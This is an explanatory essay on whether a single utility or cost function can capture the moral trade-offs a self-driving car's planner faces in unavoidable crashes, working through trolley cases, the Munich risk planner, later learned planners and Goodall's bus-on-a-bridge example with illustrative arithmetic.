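# Can a utility function capture the moral trade-offs in self-driving car crashes?

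## Unavoidable crashes and what a utility function is

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is driven by software, with no human standing by to take over in an emergency. Its motion planner, a part of that software, compares possible paths and picks one, typically by giving each path a number. On an ordinary trip, the numbers reflect things like comfort, progress and distance from the kerb. In an unavoidable crash, where every available manoeuvre leads or very probably leads to a collision, the same numbers help determine who gets hurt and how badly. Since about 2014, engineers, philosophers and lawyers have argued over what the numbers should represent and whether a single number per option can capture everything that matters morally about that option.

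*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives an early example. An AV is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The AV can steer left and off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can meet the bus head-on, in a moderate crash that involves both. Or it can try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back towards its own lane, nobody crashes, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely. If it stays in the AV's lane, the two vehicles collide off-centre, which is more dangerous than a full frontal impact.

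### Why a perfect car can still crash

Better sensors and faster computers will make the bridge case rarer, but momentum limits how quickly a car can stop or turn, so some crashes will remain unavoidable. *Inevitable Collision States* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) gave the name "inevitable collision state" to a state, including speed as well as position, from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the vehicle follows. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the simple example of a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, where no steering or braking can prevent a crash. The zone in front of an obstacle from which a vehicle cannot escape grows with the square of its speed. A car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 48 metres from 100 km/h.

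A car can be programmed never to enter an inevitable collision state when the only obstacle is a wall. With other road users, the planner has to predict where they will go, and Fraichard, in later work on self-driving vehicles, describes two ways of doing this, neither satisfactory. The planner can assume that every pedestrian and vehicle might go anywhere it physically can, but then the possible positions spread until they cover the whole road and no safe path remains. Or it can use probabilities, which let it find a path but not guarantee that the path is safe. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, by Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, describes the same trade-off for robots moving through crowds. A robot that avoided every possible inevitable collision state had to stop and wait too often, so their method accepts a certain probability of collision.

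Even standing still is no refuge. Fraichard proposes a weaker guarantee, that the vehicle will at least be at rest if a collision happens, and points out that no collisions would occur if everything on the road met that standard. Human drivers don't meet it. Goodall imagines an AV waiting at a traffic light, boxed in by queued vehicles on every side, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Perfect knowledge and instant reactions might soften that impact, but they can't prevent it. (How often a real AV reaches such a state with a meaningful choice still open is disputed.)

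A human driver on the bridge would react in the moment, but Goodall stresses that the AV's response goes back to logic a programmer wrote months or years earlier, with time to think. This description doesn't fully fit cars that rely on machine learning, where software derives its own rules from examples. Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that designers of these cars shape crash behaviour by choosing the training examples, marking some responses as desirable, and deciding what share of the data should show crashes. A car trained without any crash examples will still respond in some way on the bridge.

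### From runaway trams to cars

Philosophers were studying similar choices long before AVs. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Foot thought the driver should clearly steer towards the one. Yet most people recoil from killing a healthy person to get "spare parts" for several dying patients, although this would also save more people than it killed. Philosophers now usually describe a surgeon who could save five patients by taking the organs of someone who came in for a routine check-up. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, uses "the trolley problem" to mean the question of why killing one to save more is permissible in some of these cases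 and wrong in others. Foot's answer was that the duty to aid people is generally weaker than the duty not to injure them. The driver will injure someone on either track, so the duty not to injure applies to both options and the driver should do the least injury possible. The surgeon, however, would injure one person in order to aid others.

A score for crash options that counts only deaths gives the driver and the surgeon the same answer. How much that should worry a designer depends on whether the difference people feel between the cases is real. Königs (2023), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, distinguishes the optimistic view that our intuitions about trolley cases respond to morally relevant differences from the pessimistic view that they don't. If the optimistic view is right, a count of deaths leaves something out, but the surgeon case is much weaker evidence against using such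 a count if the pessimistic view is right.

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) was among the first papers to examine how the AV version differs from the tram case. In the tram case, whoever is on the chosen track is certain to die. Foot conceded that a real man might find a foothold on the tunnel wall, but set that uncertainty aside. An AV's planner can't do so, because it has only predictions to work with. Teachers of the trolley problem also tell students to ignore who would go to prison, whereas after a real crash, Nyholm notes, questions of legal and moral responsibility arise immediately. Finally, the people on the tracks are all equally innocent, while many people in traffic have helped create the danger they are in. Basl and Behrends reply that a philosopher can invent a switch that works 80 percent of the time, or add a liability regime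 to the story. That seems right, since the differences are details that the standard cases lack and an author can add.

### What the numbers mean

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with better outcomes getting higher numbers. Suppose a cyclist in front of an AV might ride on unhurt, break a leg, or die. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 rank these outcomes correctly, and so do 100, 99 and 0. If only the order of the numbers carries information, the function is ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that any other numbers in the same order represent such a ranking equally well.

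That freedom is harmless until the choice involves risk. Suppose one manoeuvre is certain to break the cyclist's leg, while another has a 90% chance of leaving the cyclist unhurt and a 10% chance of killing them. With the first set of numbers, the gamble has an average score of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, against 2 for the broken leg, so the planner chooses the gamble. With the second set, the gamble averages 90, against 99 for the broken leg, so the planner chooses the broken leg. Both sets rank the outcomes in the same order, but they lead to opposite manoeuvres.

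A planner that deals in probabilities therefore needs a cardinal function, in which the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. The standard way to measure those gaps uses gambles, and goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. If death is set at 0 and being unhurt at 1, the value of a broken leg depends on what chance of death, with the cyclist otherwise unhurt, would make a gamble exactly as bad as a certain broken leg. If that chance is 2 in 100 (a figure made up for the arithmetic), the broken leg has a utility of 0.98, because 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. The zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once they are chosen, the gambles determine every other value.

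Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · u(x)

Here a is the act, x is a possible outcome, P(x | a) is the probability of that outcome given the act, and u(x) is its utility. The gamble with the cyclist's life has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The certain broken leg has 0.98, so it is the better option. Not everyone accepts the averaging step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the theory, including risk aversion and goods that cannot be compared.

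Engineers usually reverse the scale. They use a cost function, which gives worse outcomes higher numbers, and the planner selects the option with the lowest expected cost. Subtracting each utility above from 1 and multiplying by 100 gives a cost of 0 for being unhurt, 2 for a broken leg and 100 for a death. The gamble then has an expected cost of 10, so the broken leg, with a cost of 2, is still preferable. Goodall's suggestion for the bridge has this form. For each path, the planner multiplies the severity of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Goodall thought that predicting the outcomes and their probabilities was the hardest part technically, and that the severity function was the hardest part morally.

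### All things considered

These definitions don't limit utility to injuries or happiness. A utility function gives higher numbers to options that rank higher, whatever the ranking is based on. For a crash, the relevant ranking is the all-things-considered ranking, which orders the options by considering harm, rights, fault, fairness and law together.

Considering only harm gives results that many people reject. Goodall's example is a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a planner that minimises harm steers toward that rider, who is then hit for having taken a precaution. Considering fault can also favour a different choice from minimising harm. Nyholm reports arguments by Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm that someone whose recklessness created the danger may be more liable to bear the risk of ending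 it. In the bridge example, the bus left its lane, but its passengers did nothing to cause that, and perhaps the driver had a heart attack. Goodall asks whether it matters if the bus is empty, or carries one passenger or three, or children. Steering off the bridge spares everyone on the bus but sacrifices whoever is inside the AV, who may have a right that the car not do so. Traffic law and the question of who will be legally responsible for the result also bear on the choice.

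A utility function ranks the options by combining all the morally relevant features of each one into a single number. In the simplest design, each feature gets a weight, a number that sets how much it counts in the total. If a death weighs 100 and a broken traffic rule weighs 1, the planner would break up to 99 rules to prevent one death. Much of the dispute is about whether rights and fault can be weighed this way.

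### Three questions in one

People who ask whether a utility function can capture the morality of a crash may be asking whether a function exists whose numbers match the correct moral ranking, whether anyone could write it down or software could learn it, or whether a car should act on it.

Whether a utility function exists is a question for mathematics and moral theory, not engineering. For a finite set of options, an ordinal function exists exactly when the ranking can compare every pair of options and contains no cycles. Anyone who doubts that the function exists must therefore find fault with the ranking, for instance by arguing that some options cannot be compared.

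If the ranking meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem guarantees that a table of numbers exists but doesn't give the numbers. Goodall concluded in 2014 that there was "no obvious way to effectively encode complex human morals in software". Hölzer (2025) argued in *Enter Technico*, a review of a book on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, that testing such software would require a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, which nobody had found. The obvious alternative is to learn from human judgments, and projects such as the Moral Machine, an online survey about crash dilemmas, have collected millions of them. Goodall saw promise in learning because translation software had improved greatly once it stopped depending on rules written by experts. But a system that learns from what people do may copy a driver who pushes another car into oncoming traffic to save himself.

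A car may be unable to use even a correct utility function. Hölzer reports that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or gender, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them, so a function that depends on such facts would have to rely on guesses. Basl and Behrends describe two programmers who share the correct principle, that they should save as many lives as possible, but disagree about training. One wants to fill half of the training data with crash scenes. The other answers that crashes are rare, and that so much crash training could make the car worse at ordinary driving and cause more crashes. If the second programmer is right, the car that saves the most lives overall may be one that, in a few rare cases, steers into five people and spares one. Their shared principle would then be a reason not to train the car to save the most people in those cases.

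Another objection, which Nyholm attributes to John Harris, is that decisions about life and death belong to slow legal and moral deliberation, and that a car which "targets" some people rather than others is passing judgment on who lives. Better numbers would not answer this objection, because someone who accepts it could grant that the function exists and that a programmer has it, and still refuse to install it.

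Answering no to the first question doesn't settle the third one either. Goodall's first step was a modest set of widely accepted rules: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users take priority. A safety metric would choose between options that the rules rank equally, and where the rules conflict or don't apply, the car should brake and evade. Someone can think a car should use this scheme without believing that it captures all of morality.

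## How a crash cost is calculated from predicted harm

A motion planner that scores crash options works in four steps. It generates possible paths, estimates how likely each path is to end in a collision with each road user, estimates how badly that collision would hurt people, and combines the results into one cost. Engineers have built working versions of all four steps, so far mostly in simulation.

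### Candidate paths and collision probabilities

A planner can only choose from the paths it generates. On Goodall's bridge, an AV that can only brake in its own lane will collide with the bus more or less head-on, however carefully its designers chose the moral weights. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) compared emergency braking with evasive steering in 1,880 simulated emergencies at one T-junction, varying the car's speed, the warning time and the grip of the road. Emergency braking alone left an average impact speed of 18.9 km/h. Evasive steering reduced the average to 9.0 km/h and avoided the collision in 81% of cases.

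*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) that several later teams have built on. Its neural network predicts the most likely path of each nearby road user and surrounds each predicted position with a two-dimensional bell curve, which is wider where the prediction is less certain. The planner uses these curves and the shapes of the vehicles to calculate the probability of a collision at each moment. The calculation covers only uncertainty about where other road users will go. It assumes that the AV has detected them correctly and will steer exactly as planned.

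### From impact to injury

How badly a collision hurts someone inside a vehicle depends largely on how abruptly that vehicle's speed changes. When two vehicles collide, the lighter one changes speed more. The Munich planner calculates the change for road user A in a collision with road user B as

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose that a car of 1.5 tonnes and a bus of 12 tonnes meet head-on, each doing 54 km/h (figures made up for the arithmetic). The square root comes to 108 km/h, the speed at which they approach each other. The car's speed changes by 96 km/h and the bus's by only 12 km/h, so the person in the car is in far more danger than the people on the bus.

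An S-shaped curve then turns the change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The numbers c₀ and c₁ set where the curve starts to rise and how steeply, and c_area adjusts for which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated these numbers from a US government sample of crash reports, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The score H is in effect the probability of a serious injury or worse.

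Other models use different physical measures for different people. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, consider a car that must hit either a rigid barrier, which endangers its two occupants, or two pedestrians. In their simulation, a car travelling at 72 km/h with 10 metres to brake is still moving at about 62 km/h on impact. The model estimates the danger to the pedestrians from the impact speed. For the occupants, it estimates how far the front of the car will crumple, and treats the risk as low up to 59 centimetres, where the crumple zone ends and the passenger cell begins. Two curves of the same general form convert the speed and the crumpling into a common cost.

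Mechanics can be used to predict how deeply a car will crumple and how fast it will hit something, but not to decide what depth of crumpling is as bad as hitting a pedestrian at 40 km/h.

### The severity term

Goodall's function combines the predictions into a single number for each path:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of one path, x is one of them, P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes the path, and s(x) is its severity. This is the expected utility formula with severity in place of utility, so the planner picks the path with the lowest expected severity, f.

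Designers can use crash data to correct a wrong probability, such as when their software gives a 10% probability to collisions that happen 30% of the time. They can't correct s this way, because how many serious injuries are as bad as one death is a moral judgment. Two engineers who agree on every fact about a crash but choose different values of s can build cars that make opposite manoeuvres, as happened with the two scales for the cyclist's injuries.

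The choice of units also affects which crash the car chooses. Harm could be measured in money, using insurers' damage estimates, but Goodall points out that the car would then steer into the cheaper of two vehicles. Goodall suggests starting instead from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine and from decisions about who receives an organ transplant, where people already have to attach numbers to hard moral choices.

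Geisslinger and colleagues tried to avoid judging whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life, so they built a harm score that doesn't separate the two. But a planner using this score still treats them as about equally bad, because a crash that will almost certainly kill someone and one that will almost certainly cause a serious but survivable injury both score close to 1.

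### The Munich planner

The risk to a road user at any moment along a path is the probability of a collision, p, multiplied by the harm, H. The planner takes the highest value of p × H as the risk for the whole path rather than adding the values up, because collision probabilities at successive moments aren't independent. Each path then has a list of risks, one for each road user.

Next, the planner sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible paths, paths that run into something as planned, paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. It chooses from the best level that has any paths in it. As long as valid paths exist, the cost also includes comfort and progress towards the destination. When none exist, as in an unavoidable crash, risk alone decides:

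J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk across all road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it falls as the risks become more equal. J_M is based on the greatest harm anyone would suffer in a collision, however unlikely the collision is. It's a version of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. J_R reduces the weight of risks to people responsible for the danger, such as a cyclist who could reach the point of collision only by breaking a traffic rule. The w's are weights.

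Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised this combination in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the objection as being that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. A small example shows how they can conflict. Suppose keeping left gives two road users risks of 0.1 and 0.3, while keeping right gives both of them 0.3. Keeping right is worse for one person and better for nobody. The average risk is 0.2 on the left and 0.3 on the right, but the difference in risk is 0.2 on the left and zero on the right. With equal weights, and the same greatest harm either way, the total cost is 0.1 higher on the left, so the planner keeps right. It would keep left if the weight on equality were less than half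 the weight on average risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose final values for the weights, which they think road users should settle by social consensus. For testing, they set the weights equal and ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some made deliberately dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the AV's own risk and a "standard" planner that ignored risk. They then looked at the 100 highest risks in each group. The risks to the AV were about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to everyone else were clearly lower under the ethical planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

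The result was weaker in the simulated crashes, where pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The team also left out the responsibility term, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the AV. When a version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, TUM (2023) announced that tests on real roads would follow with its research car, EDGAR.

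### What later planners changed

*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023) added a further term that penalises a path when its total risk exceeds a reference value, and also improved the network that predicts other people's movements. Over 2,000 scenarios from the same collection, total harm fell from 22.35 with the original planner to 18.16, and the share of scenarios that the AV completed rose from 70.7% to 78.0%. However, harm to pedestrians and cyclists, the least protected people, rose from 3.11 to 3.45, an increase that the total alone would hide. Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on their new term may be the cause.

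Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, turned to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Their software earns 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, with smaller amounts for speed, progress and smoothness. Risk enters separately, through an ethical cost that uses the Munich harm formula and the terms for average risk, equality and greatest harm. The software must earn as many points as it can while keeping the accumulated ethical cost below a limit, so the ethical cost works as a cap. (The points also contain a severity judgment, since hitting a pedestrian costs one and a half times as much as hitting a car.)

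Li and Okhrin trained the software on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. Under the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.398 for software trained without an ethical cost. The AV's own risk also fell, from 0.082 to 0.029, perhaps because an AV that keeps its distance from others is less likely to be in a crash.

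The situations the software trained on seem to have mattered at least as much as the form of the score, which fits the point Basl and Behrends make about training data. When Li and Okhrin subtracted the same ethical cost from the reward instead of using a cap, the risk to others was 0.158, more than twice as high as with the cap. But the capped software was also trained with a method that replayed rare dangerous moments more often. Without this method, it scored 0.165, no better than the version that subtracted the cost. The software also received the exact position of everyone nearby, which a real car doesn't have.

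Tolksdorf and colleagues asked from whose perspective a planner should estimate risk. An AV overtaking a slower car may detect it clearly while passing through its driver's blind spot. The manoeuvre looks safe from the AV's perspective, but the other driver has little idea where the AV is. The team compared three planners. The "egoistic" planner used risks estimated from the AV's perspective, the "altruistic" planner used risks estimated from the other road users' perspectives, and the "collective" planner averaged the two. Across 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner cut the risk cost for each of the other road users by between 8.4% and 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, and raised the AV's own by between 7.5% and 8.7%. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put so much risk on the AV.

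These percentages depend on how uncertain other drivers are about the AV's next move. Models of that uncertainty are still at an early stage, so the team set it by hand at three levels. Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the Munich planner for ignoring differences in what road users can predict and in how badly a collision would hurt them. The criticism seems right about prediction but is harder to accept about injury, because the Munich formula gives the car in the example above a change of speed eight times that of the bus.

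In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) let software learn part of the score from human judgments. They wrote 200 scenarios with an unavoidable collision, in which the car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two raters with no training in ethics compared pairs of responses and said which was more ethical. A model of their preferences supplied 70% of the reward, and fixed safety rules supplied the rest.

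The team then checked the software against a rule of minimising pedestrian casualties. It followed the rule in only 42.5% of the test scenarios, although always swerving left would have matched the rule in half of the full set. In about half of the scenarios, it chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had favoured, over the fewest casualties. Its agreement with the rule improved substantially when the team removed the human ratings from training. Mbrice and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the ethics people profess and the ethics they reward, but they concede that two raters can't represent people in general. The result does show that a learned score can differ greatly from the principle its designers intended.

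### The bridge in numbers

None of these tests shows how a planner would handle Goodall's bridge, but the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the AV has one occupant and the bus has ten people on board, including the driver. All the probabilities here are invented. Driving off the bridge kills the AV's occupant with probability 0.9 and harms nobody on the bus. In a head-on collision, the risk of death is 0.4 for the occupant and 0.06 for each person on the bus. Trying to squeeze past the bus has a 0.2 chance of avoiding a crash. If it fails, the risk of death is 0.6 for the occupant and 0.06 for each person on the bus.

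If every death has a severity of 1 and nothing else counts, Goodall's function gives the expected number of deaths. For squeezing past, this is 0.8 × (0.6 + 10 × 0.06) = 0.96.

| Manoeuvre | Occupant's risk of death | Risk for each person on the bus | Expected deaths | Chance of no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Meet the bus head-on | 0.40 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0 |
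| Squeeze past | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.96 | 0.2 |

Leaving the bridge has the fewest expected deaths, so a planner that minimises the total drives its own occupant off the edge. Maximin leads to the head-on collision with the bus, because the occupant is the person in most danger whatever the car does, and that danger is lowest, at 0.40, in that collision. A planner that maximises the chance of avoiding a crash will try to squeeze past. All three planners can use the same predictions and differ only in the rule they apply to them.

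The total also assumes that the occupant counts the same as anyone else. A manufacturer might prefer otherwise, since few people want to buy a car that would sacrifice them for strangers. Goodall warned that a preference for the occupants could sit unnoticed inside a neural network and come to light only in long-term crash statistics. If the occupant's death has weight w and every other death has weight 1, the costs are:

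- leaving the bridge: 0.9w
- squeezing past: 0.48w + 0.48
- meeting the bus head-on: 0.4w + 0.6

Leaving the bridge has the lowest cost until w reaches about 1.14. Squeezing past has the lowest cost from there to 1.5, and the head-on collision does above 1.5. A manufacturer that valued its customer just 15% more than a stranger would therefore change what the car does. With a weight of 2, the car would do exactly what a maximin planner does, so an investigator couldn't tell from the wreckage alone whether the designer had favoured the customer or the person in most danger.

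The Munich formula also leads to the head-on collision if the risk of death is used as its harm score. It averages risk over road users and counts the whole bus as one. The average is (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45 for leaving the bridge, (0.4 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.23 for the head-on collision, and about 0.26 for squeezing past. The equality and greatest-harm terms are also lowest for the head-on collision, so changing the weights between the three terms wouldn't change the choice. The formula keeps the AV on the bridge because it gives ten people on a bus the same weight as one person on a bicycle.

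### How many people are on the bus?

Calculating expected deaths requires the number of people in danger, but an AV may not be able to see how many are on a bus. With the risks above, the head-on collision has the lowest total if there are up to six people on the bus. Squeezing past has the lowest total with seven or eight, and leaving the bridge with nine or more, so one unseen passenger can determine whether the car drives off the bridge.

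A defender of the calculation can reply that the planner should use the average number of people on the bus. If the bus is equally likely to carry one person or nineteen, the average is ten, the totals are the same as in the table, and leaving the bridge is still the best option. This is mathematically correct, but half the time the bus would have only its driver on board, and the car would have taken a path with 0.90 expected deaths when a head-on collision had 0.46. Someone would have to defend that choice to the occupant's family by citing how full buses usually are. A maximin planner avoids this problem because it chooses the head-on collision however many people are on the bus, but it ignores numbers that most people think matter.

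### Rough injury models

The estimates of injury risk are also uncertain. Pickering and Burnham take their pedestrian figures partly from a British study that recorded only 108 crashes between vehicles and pedestrians. They say that impact speed, pedestrian age and vehicle type all strongly affect injury, but they hold age and vehicle type fixed to keep the model simple. They also use a 1980 British study, which found that about a third of severe injuries happened below 30 km/h, though they note that car design has improved since then.

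Errors of this size don't always matter. If a model overstates every risk of death by the same proportion, correcting it lowers all the totals by that proportion, and their order stays the same. If one option is far better than the others, even a crude model will identify it. Neither condition holds in the bridge case. Suppose the true risk to each person on the bus is 0.05 rather than 0.06, whether the AV hits the bus head-on or while squeezing past. The total for squeezing past falls to 0.88, while the other two manoeuvres come to 0.90 each. An error of one percentage point, which a sample of 108 crashes could easily produce, is enough to change which manoeuvre has the lowest total.

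Geisslinger and colleagues accept that their risk model is simplified and that a planner will sometimes make ethical mistakes, but they don't think this is a reason to leave ethics out of the software. They point out that human drivers mostly react by instinct instead of calculating. This is a fair defence of using a rough model, since a car with no model would also hit someone, but a weaker defence of acting on a difference of 0.02 between two totals. A planner could treat totals that close as a tie and choose on some other basis.

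### The helmet problem

Better data would make another problem worse. A planner that minimises harm steers towards the person more likely to survive, such as the rider with the helmet in the example of the two motorcyclists. Goodall notes that it would also steer towards the car with the higher safety rating, and that people differ in how likely they are to survive the same crash. According to US fatality data that Goodall cites, when a male and a female driver of similar age collide, the woman is 28% more likely to die. A 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver twice as likely as a sober one. An AV that used all this information to minimise deaths would steer towards young, sober men. In this respect, the crude model that treats every pedestrian as the same age is fairer than an accurate one.

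The most direct reply is to leave such facts out of the calculation. The Munich harm model excludes age, gender and quality of life. It uses mass, speed, angle and area of impact, and whether someone is inside a vehicle, so two riders who differ only in their helmets get the same score. If the risk of death is 0.2 for the rider with a helmet and 0.5 for the one without (invented figures again), a planner that picks between them at random produces 0.35 expected deaths, compared with 0.2 if it always hit the rider with the helmet. Anyone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters will find that indefensible. Most people would probably accept it, at least in a case as rare as this one, because the alternative penalizes a rider for wearing a helmet.

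The exclusion is also incomplete, because mass stays in the formula. People in a heavy car get a lower harm score than people in a light one, so a planner that must hit one of the two may still have some reason to choose the heavy car, although the self-driving car's own occupants would then take more of the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues would not regard this as wholly unfair, since their responsibility term deliberately assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle according to its mass, on the grounds that heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. But a family that bought a heavy car for its safety might have the same objection as the rider with the helmet.

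A defender of minimising harm could also reply that the planner should count long-term deaths. If AVs steered towards riders with helmets, some riders might stop wearing them and more people would eventually die, so a planner that counted those deaths would not steer towards helmets. But the incentive to stop wearing a helmet is probably too weak for this reply to work. A helmet protects its wearer in every crash, while an AV would very rarely choose between two motorcyclists, so a sensible rider would keep wearing one whatever the software did. And if riders did keep wearing helmets, there would be no extra deaths to count, yet steering towards the rider with the helmet would still seem unfair.

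The remaining option is to add a penalty for unfairness to the crash cost. With the invented risks above, hitting the rider with the helmet causes 0.3 fewer expected deaths, so a penalty above 0.3 for hitting someone because they took precautions would stop the car from choosing that rider. The car still uses a single score, but it no longer measures only harm, and the designer has to say how many deaths avoiding the unfairness is worth.

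## Whether cars face such choices at all

The calculations so far assume that a car can reach a point where it must hit someone but can still influence whom. Königs calls this the dominant view and adds that a car needn't be fully automated to face such a dilemma, as long as its software makes the crash decisions for the driver. But several critics think that these situations will hardly ever occur, or that they misrepresent how AVs drive. If they are right, it may not matter much whether a utility function could rank the options on Goodall's bridge.

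### Too slow to crash or too fast to choose

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that a car facing an unavoidable crash can rarely make a meaningful choice. As Keeling (2019) summarises the argument in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a dilemma, since it can usually just stop. At speeds high enough to create a dilemma, the car is unlikely to have enough control to decide who gets hurt.

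Rough arithmetic supports only the first half of this. If the tyres can push the car sideways at 8 metres per second every second, the same rate used earlier for braking, and the software reacts instantly, the car takes about 0.7 seconds at any speed to move two metres sideways, which is enough to miss a pedestrian.

| Speed | Road needed to stop | Road needed to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
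| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 9.8 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 20 m |

At 30 km/h, the car needs less road to stop than to steer around someone, so Himmelreich is right that it has no hard choice to make. At 50 km/h, there is a zone about two metres long in which a pedestrian is too close for the car to stop but far enough away for it to steer around them. At 100 km/h, that zone is almost 30 metres long. On these figures, the faster car has more room to choose, the opposite of what the argument predicts. The figures overstate the fast car's room to steer, because it would finish the manoeuvre sliding sideways at about 20 km/h and would need more road to straighten out, but speed alone still doesn't remove the choice.

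David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, makes a stronger claim. In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported his view that the trolley problem is a myth because a self-driving car should in theory always be able to prevent an accident. That may be true of a car alone on the road with fixed obstacles, but it isn't true of Goodall's car, which is standing at a traffic light when a truck hits it from behind. That car has no meaningful choice, though, so the example refutes Twohig's claim but not Himmelreich's.

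### Always brake in a straight line?

Another way to get rid of the dilemma is to accept that a car could swerve but argue that it never should. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, considers a well-maintained car that is about to hit one obstacle and would hit another if it swerved, where neither is another vehicle on the road. Davnall argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky option.

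The main reason to brake rather than swerve is that tyre grip used for turning isn't available for braking. If a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead and the car is doing 50 km/h, full braking reduces the impact speed to about 21 km/h. A full swerve misses the pedestrian, but the car is still doing close to 50 km/h when it reaches anyone standing to the side. Sharp steering also risks a loss of control, which is especially dangerous on a street so crowded that every path ends in a collision. To know that a swerve was worth these risks, the car would need detailed information about its surroundings, and Davnall thinks sensor limits and privacy concerns will prevent it from getting much of that information. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google, said in 2016 that the answer to these dilemmas was "almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

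Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also concludes that AVs should not swerve when casualties are unavoidable. Lawlor addresses the argument even to people who think diverting the trolley is permissible.

Braking is probably the right answer in a large share of emergencies, but Davnall's solution only covers cases with a single vehicle, so it doesn't cover the bus on Goodall's bridge. It also doesn't apply when the car has free space to steer into, which may be why evasive steering did so much better than braking in the simulations by Arab and colleagues.

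Choosing the "least risky" option also involves comparing risks to different people. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and five people are standing 25 metres ahead, with one person to the side. Even if the car brakes, it will hit the five at about 69 km/h, which could easily kill them all. Whether swerving is riskier depends on how likely each person is to die and on how the planner adds up those risks. Arguing that the car should still brake requires a further reason, such as a moral objection to steering at a bystander or a doubt that the car can count people reliably. Always braking in a straight line is also a policy about who gets hit, because it puts the risk on whoever is in front of the car.

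### What unrealistic cases can show

Keeling is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AVs will never meet a trolley case, and denies that this makes the cases irrelevant. The comparison is with the ideal gas law in physics:

PV = nRT

Here P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is its temperature and R is a constant. The law describes a gas of particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law describes well how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. In the same way, an idealised crash can show which properties of an action affect whether it is permissible, and actions in real crashes can have the same properties.

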